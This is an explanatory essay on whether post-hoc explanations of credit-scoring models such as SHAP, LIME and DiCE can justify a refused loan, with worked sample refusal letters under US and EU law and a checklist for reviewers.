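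A more radical reply is that a decision-maker can defend the results of using a model without defending its factors. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for the way its use distributes benefits and harms. They argue that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it, just as people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. But people would rightly distrust a formula for allocating donor organs that marked patients down for driving a red sports car, even if they understood the formula perfectly.

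Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue for kidneys. A model puts 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 healthy black patients in their twenties. Tom, who is black, is 57th. Explaining how the model reached that order would not satisfy him, and Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify his place. To defend the order, the hospital would have to argue about need, the chance of a successful transplant, years of life gained and equal treatment. A lottery could in theory have produced the same order fairly, but they think a lottery is usually the wrong way to allocate scarce organs.

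This is a sensible way to judge a policy, and it shows that the sceptic's first premise is too strict if it is applied to whole systems. But it does not justify refusing a particular person because someone else missed a payment.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic and colleagues base their view on philosophers' distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not they move anyone. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have a disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains his action but is a poor justification for it, because he could have had the test at his doctor's without putting anyone at risk.

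In the loan example, the closest thing to a motivating reason would be whatever actually lowered the score, since a scorecard has no motives. A normative reason would be a fact that supports refusing the loan, such as evidence that the applicant cannot afford the repayments. Babic and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. These methods also don't reliably provide good normative reasons, because their calculations don't take into account what is morally relevant.

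Babic and Cohen had already made the first part of this case in more detail in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), where they call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They imagine a law school that admits students with a neural network and explains each rejection with a straight-line formula fitted to the network near that student's results. Two rejected students could compare letters and find that the formula in each letter would have admitted the other.

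They also imagine a prisoner asking a clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison, and gives that as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, the clerk could have found that pattern just as easily.

The comparison is a little unfair because the clerk can only look at past results, whereas an analyst can rerun the model with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. Two people may also get different explanations because different facts led to their refusals. The accusation of insincerity is justified when a lender says it applies a formula to everyone, but the formula matches the model only for applicants similar to one person.

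Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read, but they would not require them everywhere, because some tasks need more complex models. With a readable model, the applicant would learn the model's true grounds for the decision, though those grounds would not necessarily be good.

### Reasons that people give afterwards

Some writers think this holds models to a higher standard than people, because judges and officials also write their reasons after making up their minds.

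Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* starts from how people normally explain their actions, which is by citing beliefs and desires. For example, a judge might say she gave a light sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was sorry. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we can usefully treat a chess computer the same way, as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, because this lets us predict its moves without studying its circuits. Zerilli argues that if an explanation of a model has roughly this form and matches how the model behaves, it is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified, even if it doesn't describe every calculation.

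This convincingly answers people who reject explanations as too shallow. It does not refute the sceptic, because an explanation that helps someone judge a decision does not by itself justify it. The judge's belief that the offender was sorry supports a light sentence only because the law accepts remorse as a ground for one. Zerilli also requires the explanation to track the model's behaviour, which rules out explanations that are merely plausible.

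A similar dispute concerns public authorities. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argued in 2023 that administrative law requires factors that favour the decision and that the official actually considered. People can state such factors when asked, they argued, and so are not black boxes in this sense. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that the law requires the institution's justifying reasons, whatever the official was thinking. In their view, a model's lack of motives does not matter if it can produce such reasons as well as a person can. They add that people are prone to invent flattering explanations of their own decisions, which is one reason the law began to require explanations that can be reviewed.

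Slosser and Olsen are right that an official's private feelings are usually irrelevant. But an institution can also misstate its reasons. The municipal fund would do this if it refused people because of their scores and left the scores out of its letters. Slosser and Olsen themselves want institutions strong enough to guard against persuasive but false explanations.

### Discovery and justification

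Górski borrows a related distinction from the philosophy of science, between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). A scientist's idea may come from a dream and still be justified if experiments support it. Górski places explanation methods in the context of discovery, because they trace how the model reached its result, and thinks refused borrowers need a justification.

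Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a court that hears an expert. A Polish court need not follow the expert's opinion and cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert has decided the matter. Likewise, a bank should say why the score matters in the particular case. He cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which advise companies to tell people which data they used and why they consider each category relevant. The German Federal Court of Justice, however, reads the right of access more narrowly.

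Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper while the borrower learns nothing useful. This combines two complaints. The first is that borrowers may not understand a table of weights, which the lender can fix by writing a clearer letter. The second is that even a clear letter may not explain why a recent move should count, and only this complaint supports the sceptic.

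The comparison with science also has a limit. An experiment can confirm an idea however the scientist arrived at it, but a lender that refused an applicant because of national origin cannot make the refusal lawful by writing a good argument for it afterwards.

### What giving reasons is for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, approach the question through the purposes that reasons serve in law. They find four:

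- **Better decisions:** people who know they will have to give reasons decide more slowly and carefully.
- **Due process:** someone who knows the reasons can prepare a challenge, and a court can review them.
- **Human agency:** giving reasons treats the person affected as someone worth answering, and the decision-maker as someone who acts for reasons.
- **Authority:** people are more willing to accept a decision that comes with reasons.

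Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explaining models to the people affected fails or is unsuitable for the first three purposes, largely because those depend on how giving reasons affects a human decision-maker. A model's output does not improve because somebody will explain it. But such explanations serve the fourth purpose very well, which the researchers consider dangerous because a fluent explanation may persuade people to accept a decision they should challenge.

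The warning is fair, but the rest of the conclusion goes too far. A duty to explain can make the people who build the model more careful, as it probably did when US lenders dropped odd scoring rules like those on Taylor's card. Faithful explanations can also help people challenge a decision, for instance one based on somebody else's missed payment.

Acceptance can also be good. Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people may accept losing a case if they feel they were treated with respect during the procedure. The danger is that the letter makes people just as likely to accept a decision whether or not it deserves acceptance. Babic and Cohen call a plausible but false reason a "moral sedative".

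### Defending grounds the model never used

A justification can be a sedative too. Suppose two people apply for the example loan with the same income, debts and record of missed payments:

| | Recent mover | Long-term resident |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 25 |
| Payment record | 20 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 |
| Level of debt | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 100 |
| Result | Refused | Approved |

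The lender writes to the recent mover that it refused the loan because of missed payments, which are strong evidence of risk and a lawful ground for refusal. A court might accept that defence. But the long-term resident missed the same payments and got the loan, so missed payments alone cannot be the lender's ground. The lender is defending a rule it does not apply, without mentioning the rule that led it to treat the two applicants differently.

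Some legal scholars would let decision-makers justify a decision with reasons that may not have led to it. As Babic and Cohen report, Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank whose model is a black box can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if it does not know what led to the refusal. Mathilde Cohen has argued more generally that officials need only believe that their stated reasons justify the decision, even if other reasons moved them.

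Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a racist judge who gives black defendants longer sentences and always says that they showed no remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason for a longer sentence, but this judge never mentions it when sentencing white defendants. Each judgment looks sound on its own, so someone could detect the pretence only by comparing many cases.

The 2026 paper seems to retreat from this position. It compares justifying a model to an appeal, in which the higher court examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking what actually motivated the judge. Babic and colleagues make an exception for evidence of a bribe. The earlier article explains that courts are tolerant because judges cannot always know their own motives and the law should not demand the impossible. That reason does not apply to a lender with a readable scorecard, who can see how the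 scorecard produced a decision.

The two positions are compatible if the decision-maker is honest about which kind of reason it is giving. Babic and Cohen suggest that the clerk could have said that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds. A lender could say the same about a model it cannot explain, but a US lender could not use that statement as an adverse action notice, which must give the factors that actually affected the decision.

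Reviewers can test whether a stated ground is the real one by checking how the model treats other people to whom that ground applies. If the lender says it refused someone for missed payments, reviewers can run the model on other files with the same missed payments and see how many it approves. They can also change only the length of residence in the refused file. In the example, 15 more points would get the recent mover the loan, which no one would suspect from reading the letter.

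US administrative law is stricter with public agencies than the comparison with appeals suggests. Babic and Cohen cite *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. An agency that does not know what its model relied on would struggle to meet this requirement, even if its lawyers could later make a good case for the decision.

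## Writing the reasons for a refused loan

The refused applicant scored 80 points and needed 100. The lender could send a US notice, a letter that aims at the European standard, or a letter that tries to justify the refusal. The tables below show what each sentence of these letters rests on:

- **the model:** the scorecard itself;
- **a tested explanation:** a calculation about the model that a reviewer has checked;
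- **outside evidence:** anything the model does not contain, such as payment records or a study of old loans;
- **a legal rule.**

### The US notice

Suppose the lender picks its reasons by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly qualified.

| Sentence | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| We have not approved your application for a personal loan. | A legal rule, which lets the lender describe the refusal in any words |
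| The principal reasons are your payment record and your length of residence. | The model, which scored both; a tested explanation, which found the largest shortfalls here; a legal rule, under which the bare names are enough |
| (The standard notice that federal law forbids discrimination in lending.) | A legal rule |

The lender does not have to call the refusal an "adverse action", according to the CFPB. It can adapt one of the sample forms in Appendix C of Regulation B or design its own, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the appendix. The letter is written for a lender that took all its facts from the application and its own files. If another company supplied the payment record, the lender would also have to disclose that it used outside information.

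No sentence in this notice relies on outside evidence, so a lender could lawfully send it without ever having checked whether recent movers default more often.

### A letter for a European borrower

Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) lets borrowers request an explanation of an automated credit assessment. Even without a request, Article 18(9) requires the lender to inform them of a refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. The lender must also mention the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. This letter includes both the explanation and the information required by Article 18(9).

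| Sentence | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| We have refused your loan after an automated assessment of your application. | A legal rule, Article 18(9) |
| Our scorecard adds up points for four factors. You scored 80, and we lend at 100 or more. | The model |
| You received 22 of 50 points for income, 20 of 45 for payment record, 10 of 25 for length of residence and 28 of 40 for level of debt. | The model |
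| Compared with people who narrowly qualified, you lost most on payment record (18 points) and length of residence (10 points). | A tested explanation |
| Full marks for payment record alone would have given you 105 points. Full marks for length of residence alone would have given you 95. | A tested explanation |
| The score is an estimate based on other people's loans, and it will be wrong if our information about you is wrong. | Outside evidence, from the lender's record of its errors; a legal rule, which requires it to explain the risks |
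| You can give us your view and ask an employee to review the assessment and the decision. | A legal rule, Article 18(8) |
| You can get debt advice from the service named below. | A legal rule, Article 18(9) |

The applicant can now check the addition and dispute the facts, but still does not know why a recent move should lower their score. EU data protection authorities went a little further in an example of a refused loan in their guidelines on the GDPR. The lender in the example tells the borrower that it regularly tests its scoring methods to make sure they remain fair, effective and unbiased. A lender should copy that statement only if it has the test results on file, because neither the scorecard nor any explanation of it can show that the statement is true.

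### Whether length of residence may count

Article 18(3) limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a borrower's financial and economic circumstances, which must also be "necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit".

It is doubtful whether length of residence is a financial or economic circumstance. The article's examples are income, other sources of repayment, assets, liabilities and other financial commitments. The list is open, so the lender could argue that length of residence belongs on it because people who have just moved often face higher rent and moving costs. But the lender could ask about rent directly, which is plainly allowed because rent is an expense. Predicting default does not make something an economic circumstance, since an applicant's email provider may predict default too and nobody would call that an economic circumstance.

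Even if the factor passes this test, the lender needs evidence that it is relevant. Suppose again that 8% of recent movers defaulted, compared with 4% of other borrowers. The lender compares recent movers with increasingly similar non-movers, then retrains the scorecard without the factor, keeping the number of approvals the same. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| | If age explains the pattern | If residence itself predicts default |
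|---|---|---|
| Gap between recent movers and others | 4 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Gap among people with similar income, debts and payment record | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Gap among people who are also the same age and were born in the same country | 0.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Defaults per 1,000 loans with the factor | 60 | 60 |
| Defaults per 1,000 loans without it | 60 | 68 |

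If the lender gets the results in the middle column, it should drop the factor, because the factor stands in for age and prevents no defaults. The results in the right column are evidence that the factor is relevant and somewhat useful, provided the lender has enough loans. If it compared 2,000 recent movers with 2,000 similar borrowers, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points, but with 200 in each group, chance could produce a gap of nearly five points.

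A factor can predict default and still lead to discrimination. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) forbids credit conditions that discriminate against people legally resident in the EU because of their nationality, their place of residence, or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age and ethnic origin. A lender that counts short residence against applicants could penalise someone for having just moved from Lisbon to Berlin. Lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, so the lender would need to show that short residence predicts default among people of the same origin and that the benefit of using it justifies its unequal effect. Article 18(3) keeps sensitive data such as ethnic origin out of the credit assessment, so the lender would need a separate, lawful way to obtain the data for this comparison.

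US lenders have less reason to collect this evidence now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B. NCLC links the change to a 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from regulation and enforcement, so federal examiners are unlikely to ask for the evidence. A lender would still be taking a risk by throwing its studies away. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

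Necessity is a stricter test than relevance. Eight extra defaults per 1,000 loans is a significant loss, but the lender should also try replacing length of residence with something more closely tied to the borrower's finances, such as rent or time in their current job. If that prevents the same defaults, length of residence is unnecessary. Proportionality depends on the size and length of the loan. A lender could more easily defend asking about someone's housing history for a loan of €30,000 over seven years than for one of €300 over three months.

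If the lender has no such evidence, it should remove length of residence from the scorecard and score the applicant again. Leaving it out of the letter is not enough, because the lender would then be defending a rule it does not apply. Suppose the points for the other factors stay the same and the pass mark falls by 20, the average that people who narrowly qualified had earned for residence. The applicant would have 70 points and need 80, so the lender would still refuse the loan, but it could honestly give payment record as the main reason. The recent mover and the long-term resident who differed only in length of residence would now both score 75 and both be refused.

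### The justification

The third letter assumes the study results in the right-hand column and a loan of €15,000 over five years. If each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repaying, a default rate of 6% at 100 points means a rate of about 11% at 80 points.

| Sentence | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| About 11% of past borrowers with your score defaulted. We lend only where we expect 6% or fewer to default. | The model, for the score; outside evidence, for the defaults |
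| Above 6%, our losses on loans like yours are higher than the interest we earn. | Outside evidence: the lender's accounts |
| Our records show that you missed a credit card payment in March. | Outside evidence: the applicant's file |
| Past borrowers who had missed a payment defaulted twice as often as others with similar incomes and debts. | Outside evidence: a study of old loans |
| You have lived at your address for eight months. Recent movers defaulted more often than other borrowers of the same age and origin with similar finances, by 3.1 percentage points. | Outside evidence: the file and the study |
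| Without this factor, about eight more of every 1,000 loans would go unpaid. We tried using rent and time in a job instead, and neither worked as well. | Outside evidence: the retrained scorecards |
| We therefore consider your length of residence relevant, necessary and proportionate for a loan of this size and length. | A legal rule, Article 18(3), applied to the evidence |
| If the missed payment is not yours, or the date of your move is wrong, we will correct it and decide again. | A legal rule, which requires accurate information and a review on request |

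Most of this letter depends on things that an explanation of the model cannot provide. The sentence about Article 18(3) is also the lender's own legal opinion. A court could accept every figure and still hold that length of residence is not an economic circumstance.

The refusal comes from the lender's own 6% limit, which the lender has to defend as a business decision. It would be misleading to write that the law forbade the loan. Article 18(6) allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet their obligations, and someone with an 89% chance of repaying is likely to repay in any ordinary sense.

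Few lenders are legally obliged to send a letter like this, although Górski argues that EU law, properly read, requires something similar. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to demand a justification for decisions involving automated processing. Even a lender that never sends the letter would benefit from drafting it, since Article 18(4) already requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they used. An employee reviewing a refusal could then work from the draft.

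### How lawyers and borrowers read explanations

The lender also has to consider whether anybody can use what it writes. In a study published in 2021, Górski and Shashishekar Ramakrishna showed lawyers passages of text in which LIME, SHAP and a similar method had marked the parts that mattered most to a classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the markings, because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. In a later study, tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike anything they worked with.

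In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a refused loan on experts in data protection law. They contacted about 30 people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts acted as a bank's legal adviser, checking explanations meant for an ordinary customer. The bank's model was a random forest trained on German credit data, with an accuracy of 81.5%.

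Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three local explanations. The three were a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of several different counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE. One rule gave the reason the model refused the loan, and the other showed what would have changed the result.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|
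| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Little help; told the customer nothing about their own case |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Divided on clarity; clearly inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful |
| DiCE | 6 | A small majority thought it would help a customer contest the decision, but not check its lawfulness |
| LORE | 4 | Opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the others |

The experts saw explanations for two customers whom the model had rated as bad risks, one correctly and one wrongly, and their answers hardly differed. This is unsurprising, because the explanations described the model equally well in both cases and did not show whether it was right. One expert thought the counterfactuals "great to make a customer happy" but could not see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. In the interviews, two experts argued for adding a justification, and one of them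 complained that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make.

Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, especially as only four of them judged LORE. The study is more useful as a guide to writing. The experts generally wanted plain text alongside any chart, and one suggested giving the main points first, then more detail for readers who want it. The European letter could open with the two main reasons and put the full list of points on a second page.

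The experts could only guess what an ordinary borrower would understand, and researchers seldom find out. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on people, and a 2023 survey in which the figure for explanation methods in general was about 20%. A lender could run its own test by giving the letter to a few dozen borrowers and asking questions with definite answers, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan by paying off all their debts. The right answer is no. If many readers say yes, the lender should rewrite the letter, even if they all say they found it clear.

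### Which method supports which sentence

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, list five technical and five legal requirements for explanations and work out how they fit together. The legal ones are:

- **normativity:** the content matches what the applicable law demands;
- **purposefulness:** it serves the law's aim, such as letting someone contest a decision;
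- **truthfulness:** it is accurate and complete;
- **intelligibility:** the reader can understand it;
- **accessibility:** the reader can easily find or obtain it.

A lender would start with normativity and purposefulness, which determine what the letter must contain and so which method to use. It would then test the resulting explanation for truthfulness and intelligibility. Truthfulness depends on four technical requirements: the explanation must match the model (fidelity), hold for new cases (accuracy), stay similar for similar people (robustness) and be equally faithful for different groups (homogeneity). Intelligibility depends on a fifth, complexity. Finally, the lender would return to the law to check for anything missing, and start again if necessary.

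The requirement of homogeneity is easy to overlook. Even if 98% of a lender's letters are accurate, most of the inaccurate ones could still go to women or people born abroad. But none of the five technical requirements tests whether a factor is a proper ground for refusal, which Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues treat as a matter of justification.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, go further and score ten explanation methods against the AI Act. They had ChatGPT draft ratings from one to five for properties such as stability, then revised all of them using published research. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, the total is the average of three scores, for faithfulness, robustness and brevity:

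SHAP: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

Anchors: (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.68

RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to find a set of if-then rules, comes third with 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.67 for DiCE and 0.40 for LIME.

The average score for Anchors, which explains a result with one short rule, is too high. The rule's brevity offsets the lowest possible rating for stability, but a lender can hardly defend a reason that might change when it runs the program again. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also doubtful, because one version of SHAP can give weight to a factor the model ignores. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores do not prove compliance. For consumer loans, the ranking is at best a rough guide, since Górski thinks Article 18(8) of the directive applies instead of Article 86.

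The ranking would matter more if the lender replaced its scorecard with a model nobody can interpret. The table shows which method could then support each kind of sentence.

| Sentence | Method that could support it | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| You received 10 of 25 points for length of residence. | None; only a readable model has such points | Not ranked |
| Payment record and length of residence counted most against you. | SHAP, with a stated reference group | 0.80 |
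| A better payment record would have got you the loan. | DiCE, confirmed by rerunning the model | 0.67 |
| We refuse nearly everyone with a missed payment and an income below €2,000. | Anchors, if repeated runs give the same rule | 0.68 |
| Recent movers default more often than similar borrowers. | None; it needs a study of old loans | – |
| Length of residence is relevant and necessary. | None; it needs that study and a legal argument | – |

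### A checklist for a reviewer or judge

The order matters, because an error in an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Find the rule.** Establish which law applied on the date of the refusal and what it required the lender to disclose, with or without a request.
2. **Check the facts.** Ask for the source of each fact about the applicant, including whose payment was late and when the applicant moved. If one is wrong, the lender should correct it and decide again.
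3. **Find out who decided.** Ask whether the score settled the matter or an employee considered something else. The reasons must include whatever the employee relied on.
4. **Repeat the calculation.** Have the lender run the same version of the model on the same file. If the score is not 80, the explanation may describe a different model.
5. **Test the stated reasons.** Ask which reference group the lender used and whether it chose the group before seeing the results. Repeat the explanation with another reasonable group, and ask about any factor that appears only then.
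6. **Look for a hidden reason.** Change only the length of residence and rerun the file. Then look for approved applicants with the same missed payments.
7. **Mark every sentence.** Write beside each one whether it rests on the model, a tested explanation, outside evidence or a legal rule. Disregard any sentence with nothing beside it.
8. **Ask for the study behind each "because".** It should compare borrowers who are alike in other respects and include enough of them to rule out chance. A chart of SHAP values is not a substitute.
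9. **Check for a forbidden ground.** See whether the pattern survives among people of the same age and origin, and whom the factor excludes. If it does not survive, the factor should go.
10. **Apply Article 18(3), where it governs the loan.** Decide whether the factor is a financial or economic circumstance, whether the lender could have managed without it, and whether it was proportionate for this loan.
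11. **Examine the review.** Find out whether the employee who reviewed the refusal read the applicant's arguments and had the power to approve the loan.
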